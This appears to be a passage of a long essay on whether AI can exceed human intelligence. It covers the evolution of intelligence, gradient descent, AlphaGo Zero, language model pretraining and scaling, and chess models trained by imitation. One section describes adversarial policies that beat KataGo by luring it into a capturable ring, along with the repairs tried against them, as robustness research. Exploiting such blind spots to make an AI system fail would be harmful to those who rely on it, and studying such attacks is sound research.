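On one theory, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. On another, it evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, self-sampling treats the theories equally, because on both of them every such being finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. Self-indication favours the first theory by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. This helps the argument about machines, but it is also a reason to distrust self-indication. Another strange result of self-indication is that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it.

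Self-sampling leaves more for evidence to decide, and some of that evidence is in the timing. Suppose that the evolution of intelligence had to pass through several hard steps in order, where a step is hard if it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. So among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it evolves as early as it did here is

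0.8ⁿ.

The probability is 21 per cent for seven hard steps, about 1 per cent for twenty, and 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. Evolution on Earth therefore probably didn't need a long series of improbable steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer from this model that at most one hard step happened in the roughly six million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. But we can infer very little from the timing about how hard each step was. A single step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the Earth's history just as well as one with odds of 1 in 10.

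### What octopuses and crows add

Observers like us were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in distantly related animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The last ancestor we share with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, although nobody had trained her to.

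Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits. Crows and octopuses evolved their abilities independently, which is good evidence that evolving such abilities from a simple nervous system did not take extraordinary luck. A repeat of evolution that began with a worm's nervous system should be able to produce them too.

Luck could still have played a role before or after this stretch. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and its neurons, or some obscure gene, may have been unusually easy to build on. Eyes similarly evolved in many lineages from a shared foundation, since all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs may have been another piece of luck that helped crows and mammals, including humans, evolve large brains, although it probably did not help octopuses.

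The step from a crow or an elephant to a human may not be very hard, even though no other living animal has taken it. The first species with technology may prevent others from following, and people have occupied that niche and driven many species extinct. Intelligent beings would then usually find themselves alone even if the step were easy. An octopus brain might also work in a way that could never lead to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program doesn't become a scientist by getting better at chess.

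If the last step took great luck, the computing estimates are too low, since engineers would have to simulate many planets to be confident of one success. This would be a much bigger problem for the plan to copy evolution than for AI in general, because engineers can study existing brains instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

### Learning from deaths and learning from gradients

Shulman and Bostrom cite the physicist David MacKay for upper limits on how much natural selection can achieve per generation, with and without sex. In his simple model, a genome has G sites, each with either a good or a bad variant, and fitness is the number of good variants. In each generation the less fit half of the population dies and the survivors have enough young to replace the dead.

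Without sex, offspring are copies of their parent apart from new mutations. The fittest type can at most double its share of the population in each generation. A doubling corresponds to one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question, so selection adds at most about one bit per generation.

Sex combines good variants from two parents, so it keeps producing genomes better than any before. This raises the limit to roughly the square root of G, as the breeder's equation shows. If half the variants in the population are good, the number of good variants per genome has a standard deviation of √G ÷ 2. The fitter half of the population averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so each generation gains about 0.4 × √G good variants, or 4,000 if G is 100 million.

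If the human and chimpanzee lines split seven million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 280,000 generations since. Without sexual reproduction, selection could have added at most 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes, in that time. With it, good variants would have filled all 100 million sites in the model after about 20,000 generations, so the limit with sexual reproduction hardly restricts what human evolution could have done.

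Real selection must have been much slower than the second figure. At most sites everyone already carries the same variant, chance causes many deaths, and selection also acts on traits related to disease, climate and everything else that affects survival. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe cite an estimate of a few bits per generation, which is probably more realistic. At three bits per generation, the total since the split is about 100 kilobytes for the whole body, and only part of that concerns the brain. The genetic changes that made people more intelligent than other apes may therefore contain little information, although even a short list of changes can be very hard to find.

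Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than natural selection does. The number of offspring an animal has doesn't show which of its genes helped, whereas gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every parameter in the network. Running the network and calculating these corrections takes only about three times as much arithmetic as running the network alone.

Suppose a network has a billion settings and we change them all slightly at random. In a space with n dimensions, a random step typically moves only 1/√n as far in the best direction as a step of the same length along the gradient, which points in that direction. For a billion settings that is about 1/32,000, and half of such steps make the network worse. Even the best of 1,000 random steps achieves only about a ten-thousandth of what the gradient step does. Gradient descent would have this large advantage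 as a search method even if natural selection had favored only intelligence.

Gradient descent, however, works only when small changes in the settings produce small, calculable changes in the objective, whereas natural selection can use any difference in survival. Engineers also have to design the network before they can train it. More importantly, gradient descent has an advantage over natural selection, but not necessarily over the brain. A child doesn't learn to talk by random mutation, and the brain's rule for changing connections between neurons may use each error nearly as well as gradient descent does.

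### Objections to using evolution as a model of AI training

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks people learn the wrong lessons from evolution because they overlook this difference. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to a prediction that AI training will at some point produce a sudden leap in ability, as human evolution seems to have done. He explains the human leap by arguing that evolution wasted nearly everything animals learned.

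If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation. In most species, all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, and only a slight change in gene frequencies carries over. Humans began to preserve some of what they learned by passing it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The fraction is a guess, and an update to a brain isn't equivalent to a change in a genome, so the exact ratio means little, but culture clearly did change faster than genes.

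Engineers put most of the computing into training one large network and keep the result, whereas a process like evolution would start millions of networks, let each learn for a lifetime, delete them all and then slightly adjust the design. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, it predicted some of the model's abilities from small networks trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing, because repeated tuning at full size would have cost too much. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, for instance if AI systems begin to do AI research. But he argues that this would be a different process, and that human evolution provides no evidence about how fast it would go.

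Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, objects to the same comparison. He likens the genome to the code that engineers write, and training to the learning a brain does in its lifetime. On this view, engineers will mostly write the learning algorithm themselves, as they do now, because an automated search that had to run a whole lifetime of learning to test each candidate would take far too much computing.

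These objections weaken the computing estimates most. The figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is for repeating evolution, which nobody plans to do, and how much computing a different method would save is unknown. The figure is therefore a poor reason to think either that human-level AI is far away or that it must be close.

These objections also weaken the argument about aim. If training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, it has to be better aimed than the brain's learning rule, not just better aimed than natural selection. A network could have a much better objective than natural selection and still learn less from each experience than a child does. The objections do not affect the claim that intelligent machines are possible, because that claim needs only one working example. They also do not affect the advantages that machines get from having more energy and no skull to limit their size.

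## AlphaGo Zero: training on exactly the goal

Go is a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, and a computer can work out the winner from the final position without human judgement. An engineer who wants a program that wins at Go can therefore reward winning itself, rather than a proxy such as a test score. This makes Go close to the most favourable case possible for premise 4, that optimisation gets further on a quantity when it rewards that quantity directly.

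DeepMind's early Go programs made only partial use of this. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), used no human games. It learned entirely by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

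### How the program learned

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives the probability of choosing each possible move. The second, v, predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training starts from random settings, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program looks ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every step the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

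Q + k × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N).

Q is the average prediction for the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the probability that the network assigned to the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and "total visits" is the number that have tried any move from the same position. The constant k sets how much the program explores.

Suppose k is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has P = 0.5, 80 visits and Q = 0.1, so its value is 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 ÷ 81 = 0.16. Move B has P = 0.1, 4 visits and Q = 0.2, so its value is 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The program tries B in the next simulation, because B has looked better so far and the program has hardly examined it. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the path to that position.

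Moves that keep looking good get the most visits. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, and these new probabilities, π, usually favour much stronger moves than the network's initial probabilities did. The program plays both sides, picking each move from π, until the game ends. It then records the result z as +1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's.

Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce

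(z − v)² − Σ πₐ × log pₐ + c × ‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the network predicted 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the term is 0.64, and if it predicted 0.8, the term is 0.04. The second term, added up over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a network that gave them 0.4 and 0.1 scores 1.33 on this term, and one that gave them 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.61. The last term is a small penalty on large values of the network's settings, θ, to keep the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

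As the network learns to copy the search, its first guesses improve, and the next search uses them to find even stronger moves. The formula rewards winning only indirectly, by training the network to predict winners and to imitate a search that looks for wins. The rules of Go connect both tasks to actual victories.

Training also included a step close to selective breeding. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. A network of equal strength would pass this test by luck only about 2 per cent of the time.

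### The results in Go, chess and shogi

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

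Much of this strength came from looking ahead. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games, the 40-day program had a rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo.

The program also had some help from its designers. They gave it a network suited to a grid and the exact rules, which it used to simulate moves. They also used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, so each position could serve as eight training examples.

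*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program trained without that last piece of knowledge or the 55 per cent test. AlphaZero still won 61 per cent of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps. In chess it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a world-champion program, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides, it won 91.2 per cent of games against the champion program Elmo. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 chips generating the games. Generating the chess games on a single chip would have taken about five years.

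Stockfish and Elmo evaluated positions with features that experts had designed and tuned over many years. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. Only the method is general, since the team trained a separate network for each game and the chess network cannot play shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in their post *AlphaZero* that AI systems that master one skill often fail when the task changes even slightly.

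### How much of the advantage came from aim?

People have played Go for only a few thousand years, and skill at it can hardly have affected how many children their ancestors had. So, as with algebra, a machine's lead over people at Go is weak evidence about general learning ability.

It is also unclear whether AlphaGo Zero had a better goal than human players. A professional who studies Go from childhood is also trying to win, and learns from wins and losses as AlphaGo Zero did, but the program had far more practice. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, so the three-day run contained some 45 such careers. The program also examined thousands of positions in the time a person needs to consider a few. These advantages in speed and endurance come from not having a human body. Machines can also win without being trained on the goal at all, as Deep Blue did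 when it defeated the world chess champion in 1997 with an evaluation function that people had largely written by hand.

A comparison between two machines is more informative. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human experts. It chose the human move in about 60 per cent of positions, more often than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was playing better within a day of training. Imitating experts is a proxy for winning, so the advantage of training on the real goal is roughly what the correlated-response formula would predict. The difference in goals may not explain the whole gap, because the two networks also learned from different games and the self-taught one could learn from the search. The result is still good evidence for premise 4 in a setting where engineers can simulate the task perfectly,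 repeat it millions of times and score every attempt.

### Losing to opponents that amateurs can beat

KataGo, a free program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not see or change the network's settings.

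The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end games too early. After the researchers blocked that method, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay people. At ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

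The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose.

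KataGo's developers then started a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original adversary won almost no games against the repaired program at first, but after further training it won 47 per cent of them at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one of the others, a defender and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

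| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practised on known attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, practised on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The programs used different amounts of search, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the repairs. More search generally helped the defenders. Another new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The repairs also increased the compute needed for an attack. Defending against any one fixed adversary took little compute, but a newly trained one could find a variation that still worked, usually a ring of a slightly different shape. Human players find all these variations about equally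 easy to handle.

The most likely explanation is that KataGo's training objective was narrower than "win at Go". It learned to beat copies of itself, and those copies never tried this strategy. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and real training covers a tiny fraction of them. So even with a perfect scoring rule, KataGo's success against copies of itself is only a proxy for success against every opponent, and it can lose to strategies it didn't meet in training.

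The contest was unfair to KataGo in one way, because the program was frozen and could not change its play after losing repeatedly to the same trick, as a person would. An opponent who could practise against a frozen human champion for millions of games might well find tricks that work every time. But people who see the ring strategy explained once can defend against it in new forms, whereas KataGo needed many examples and still failed on variations. Handling unfamiliar problems is part of general intelligence, and here amateurs did it better than a program that would easily beat them in an ordinary game.

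### No free lunch

AlphaZero's general method produced three specialists, and some critics of the idea of superhuman AI think a true generalist would always lose to specialists. Kelly, who also suggested that humans may already be at the maximum, compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel bases the argument on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search and optimisation in 1997.

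Suppose a problem assigns a value to each of a finite number of options, and a search method tries m of them without trying any twice. For any two methods A and B, and any sequence of values y that they might find,

Σ P(y | f, m, A) = Σ P(y | f, m, B),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. P(y | f, m, A) is the probability that method A finds the values y in m tries on problem f. If all problems count equally, every method therefore does equally well on average.

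One method can be better than another once the problems have some pattern. Suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. Opening any two boxes, in any order, reveals at least one prize in six of the eight. If the first box is always empty, only four arrangements remain. Opening the second and third boxes then reveals at least one prize in three of the four, while opening the first and second reveals a prize in only two.

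The theorem depends on averaging over all possible problems with equal weight. In nearly all of those problems, the options' values are like random noise, so the options already tried give no clue about the rest. On that average, people and mice both do no better than blind guessing. If the theorem ruled out machines more intelligent than people, it would also rule out people being more intelligent than mice.

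In Hoel's version of the principle, improving one mental ability tends to impair others. He cites savants, who have one extraordinary skill and severe difficulties elsewhere, and compares general intelligence to a nonexistent organism that could thrive in every environment. The theorem doesn't support this. A method that succeeds on some problems must fail on others, but those others can all be patternless problems that nobody will ever need to solve.

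In a reply to both writers, the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that what matters is skill at predicting and influencing the real world, which presents only a small and highly structured subset of all possible problems. It adds that human brains use a lot of their capacity for things a machine doesn't need to do, such as running a body, being likeable and keeping up with group politics. A machine could give up those abilities in exchange for better reasoning, so it would have room to surpass people even under a strict tradeoff.

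This second reply is weaker than the first. If bodily and social tasks used three-quarters of the brain's capacity, dropping them all would let the rest become four times as large, which is a small gain compared with what a data centre can add. A machine that works with people would also still need some social skill.

Differences in overall resources can hide a real tradeoff. For example, people with higher incomes tend to spend more on both housing and cars, although every pound spent on one is unavailable for the other. Mental abilities could likewise trade off against each other even though people who are better at one tend to be better at others, a pattern the post also cites as evidence against a tradeoff.

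Hoel's point about specialists is partly right, because a program built for one task will often beat a general one with the same resources. But a general method can produce the better specialist. AlphaZero's general way of learning produced a chess program that beat Stockfish, which was built on decades of work on chess alone.

### A formula for general intelligence

If some minds really are better than others across the problems that matter, perhaps engineers could write down a score for general intelligence and train on it. Hoel himself recommends a definition by Shane Legg, whose ideas about selecting for intelligence appeared earlier, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

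Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score. π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far (in AlphaGo Zero, π meant the search probabilities). Each μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

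The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, so that their weights were 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in them would score 0.128. An agent that earned 0.5, 0.9 and 1 would score only 0.092, despite its much higher total reward, because it did worse in the simplest environment. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply here because the weights are unequal, so agents that exploit simple patterns score higher than agents that don't.

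No computer can calculate this score, because no program can find K in every case. Suppose one could. Then you could write a second program that goes through all possible environments in order until it finds one with a complexity of more than a million bits, and simulates it. The second program needs only the first program, a loop and the number one million, which might take 10,000 bits. But this means a 10,000-bit program simulates an environment whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

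Even with K known, the sum has infinitely many terms, and calculating the reward in some environments would require running them forever. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language can add or remove a fixed number of bits, and a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight about a millionfold.

By contrast, a computer can work out the exact result of a finished game of Go in a fraction of a second, and AlphaGo Zero received 4.9 million such results in three days. Engineers could approximate Legg and Hutter's score by generating short random programs and testing an agent in each one, but they would have to limit the number, length and running time of the programs. Most short programs also don't resemble a conversation, a laboratory or a business. An agent could therefore do very well on such a sample and still fail at the tasks people care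 about, just as KataGo failed in positions that had never come up in its own games.

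## Language models trained to predict the next word

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero directly on the task its engineers wanted it to do, and got a specialist. The most general AI systems so far started with a much less direct target. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, engineers adjust a neural network to predict the next word of a text, and repeat this for trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. They do not train it directly for intelligence, truth or any other particular task at this stage. The great practical advantage of this target is that nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text already contains the right answers.

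Strictly speaking, the network predicts tokens, which are common words or pieces of longer ones. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

### How training scores a prediction

At each point in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log₂ P(next token, given the text so far).

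A language model's score on each token (a word or part of a word) is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The average score over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, which gradient descent lowers. If "The cat sat on the" is followed by "mat", a model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.25 scores 2 bits, and one that gave it 0.5 scores 1 bit. A model that gave it 0.001 scores about 10 bits, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Researchers also use perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely words.

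One term in AlphaGo Zero's formula is the same calculation. AlphaGo Zero's network had to match the probabilities from a search, whereas a language model has to match what people wrote.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. For example, if three-quarters of all texts with a certain opening continue with "rain" and the rest with "snow", the model minimizes its loss on the next word by giving "rain" a probability of 75% and "snow" 25%.

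| Probability given to "rain" | Probability given to "snow" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.94 |

No model can average less than 0.81 bits here, however intelligent it is, because nothing in the opening settles which word will follow.

### What a low loss requires

Many predictions need only spelling or stock phrases, but others need grammar, facts or inference. After "The keys to the cabinet", the word "are" is more likely than "is", and a model can predict this reliably only if it connects the verb with "keys". Completing "The capital of Mongolia is" requires a fact. Completing "Ann is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Carl, so the youngest is" requires an inference, unless the model has already seen that sentence. Engineers don't ask for these abilities, but a network that acquires them gets a lower loss.

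The loss counts every token equally, however important it is. Suppose that learning to make a certain inference raises the probability of the right word from 0.01 to 0.9, which saves 6.5 bits each time. If the inference comes up once in a million tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.0000065 bits. Learning to predict "the" slightly better, which might save 0.01 bits on one token in twenty, lowers the average loss nearly 80 times as much. Training therefore rewards common patterns far more than rare ones. *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the uneven frequency of facts in training text as a main source of hallucinations, the false statements that models present as true.

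### Scaling laws

Larger networks and more text lower the loss in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described the pattern with power laws. If data and computing are plentiful, the loss L depends on the number of settings N as

L = (N₀ ÷ N)^α,

where N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. If α were 0.1, doubling the size of the network would lower the loss by about 7 per cent, and halving the loss would take a network about 1,000 times as large.

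A later version adds a floor:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

D is the number of tokens in the training text, and A, B, α and β are again fitted constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) interprets E as the unpredictability of the text itself, like the 0.81 bits in the example.

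Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computing. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they concluded that engineers who double the size of a network should also double the amount of training text. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many settings as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on four times as much text. Because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of settings multiplied by the amount of text, the two models took about the same computation to train. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, it answered 67.5 per cent correctly, over 7 points more than Gopher.

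Neither model was trained to pass exams. Chinchilla's higher score was a correlated response to better prediction, and such responses are not always dependable. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) cautions that scaling laws describe pretraining loss, and that a model's later performance on particular tasks can follow a different pattern.

### Two indirect routes to general ability

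Gradient descent increases a network's abilities where they help it predict text, much as natural selection increased intelligence where it helped animals reproduce. Intelligence is not the explicit objective of either process, but neither produces it by accident. In this sense, the weak reading of premise 2 also applies to language models.

Gradient descent's advantage over natural selection in feedback is especially large for language models, because they learn from their prediction error on every token. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

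Evolution built up everything through births and deaths, whereas a language model learns from what people have already found out and written down. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He meant that it is a practical way to give a system the built-in abilities that animals inherit.

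Patel objected that evolution provides a way of acquiring knowledge, not the knowledge itself. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, or more than 30,000 for every letter, so the genome can't record them one by one. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds general methods, such as picking up a new pattern from a few examples in the prompt without changing the network's weights. A model that does this has learned how to learn, which is closer to what evolution gave the brain. Karpathy suspects that the stored knowledge holds models back by letting them rely on memory, and he would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

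Natural selection also penalizes mistakes about the world in a way that next-word prediction does not. An animal that believes thin ice is thick may drown. A language model does not act during pretraining, so its mistakes have no such consequences. If most writers repeat a false claim, the model gets a lower loss by predicting that claim.

Language models fit the argument about aim less well than AlphaGo Zero does. Predicting text is probably tied more closely to intelligence than reproduction is, but nobody chose it as a measure of intelligence. Much of the models' success comes from the dense feedback of gradient descent, which is an advantage in search, and from the vast supply of text that intelligent beings had already written.

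### Models that predict better than people

By 2022, language models were better than people at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read random passages of web text and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time, and even a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

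The players were at a disadvantage because tokens often break words in odd places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, but the models stayed ahead. The gap was also smaller in an earlier experiment with a podcast transcript, where a group of 50 people scored 28 per cent and GPT-2 scored 36 per cent.

Guessing the likeliest token is not quite what models train to do, so the team also estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. If r(x) is how many times as likely a person thinks token x is as the true one, the probability they give to the true token is

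1 ÷ Σ r(x),

summed over all tokens, including the true one. Suppose there are only three candidates, "mat" is the true one, and a person thinks "rug" is equally likely and "sofa" half as likely. Their probability for "mat" is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.4. To avoid asking about every token, the team used alternatives that a small GPT-2 model proposed and corrected for this choice.

People again did worse than small models. This result is less reliable than the first, because it is based on 120 passages, the players could choose only 11 confidence levels from 1 to 99 per cent, and some found the scoring hard to understand.

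None of this made GPT-2 or GPT-3 more intelligent than the players, who could write more coherently than GPT-2. A writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, whereas a predictor has to assign accurate probabilities to all the ways any author might have continued it. Much of that skill is knowing names, habits of style and web page layouts. After "Elvis Presley was born in", a model trained on thousands of biographies will give "Tupelo" a high probability, while many readers would expect only the name of some town. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) links models' advantage to memorised knowledge and a short-term memory for text that people lack. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could predict words better than people and still be poor at planning.

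As with Go, a machine's lead at predicting the next word is little evidence of how well it learns in unfamiliar situations. The people it was compared with had not even practised the task, whereas Go professionals train from childhood.

### Does imitation stop at the human level?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. New theorems and technologies are by definition missing from existing text. A model may also repeat its sources' mistakes. A model trained on the writings of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the will of God, and more text from that period would not have corrected it. People got beyond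 such explanations by doing experiments.

The usual reply is that predicting people's writing can be harder than producing it. A reporter can look up an election result before writing it down, but a model that hasn't seen the result would have to forecast the vote. A mathematician may work on a proof for a month before writing it out, while the model has to predict each line as it comes. The model also has to predict the writing of chemists, lawyers, poets and everyone else on the internet, which no single writer could do. The task therefore doesn't limit a model to the ability of the best writer, or of any human.

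This reply is correct about the task, but the task alone doesn't determine what a network will learn. Animals would also benefit from perfect weather forecasts, but none has evolved the ability to make them. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people can equally be described as predictors of what they will sense next. That task is also limitless, because what people sense is affected by everything from subatomic physics to other people's plans, and human brains have learned only part of it. How far a model gets depends on its size, its data and its learning method. A network with limited capacity may never learn to forecast elections if using the same capacity for other predictions lowers the loss more.

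### Chess models that beat the players they copied

Experiments can settle part of the dispute. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first prove a simple version of the cap in *Transcendence*. If several experts answer the same questions and contribute equally to the training data, and the model reproduces the mixture of their answers exactly, its average score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

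The proof fails if the model does not reproduce the mixture exactly. Users can set a language model's temperature, τ, which changes each probability P to a value proportional to P^(1/τ). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. Near 0, the model almost always gives its most likely answer, which works like a majority vote among the experts. Suppose chess players find the good move in some position 40 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are split evenly between three bad moves, a model near temperature 0 will almost always play the good move, but if they all make the same mistake, it will almost always repeat that mistake.

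| Temperature | Model plays the good move, if mistakes are split three ways | Model plays the good move, if everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 2% |

Voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person and makes shared ones worse.

To test this, the team trained networks on chess games from the website Lichess between players below a certain rating. They gave the networks each game as a string of characters, without a board, the rules or any reward for winning. To find each network's rating, the team played it against weakened versions of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, well above the rating of any player in their training data.

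The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data contained too little variety. In common positions, the stronger players' moves were more alike, so a vote would remove fewer individual mistakes. Frequent blunders may explain most of the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they do not seem to explain the gap between 1500 and 2000.

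Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably those where a blunder would decide the game. This network would still be expected to lose more games than it won against Stockfish's lowest setting on Lichess. AlphaZero, which trained on winning, had beaten Stockfish at full strength years earlier, so imitation surpassed these amateurs but remained far below the level reached by training on the goal itself. The team also says that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

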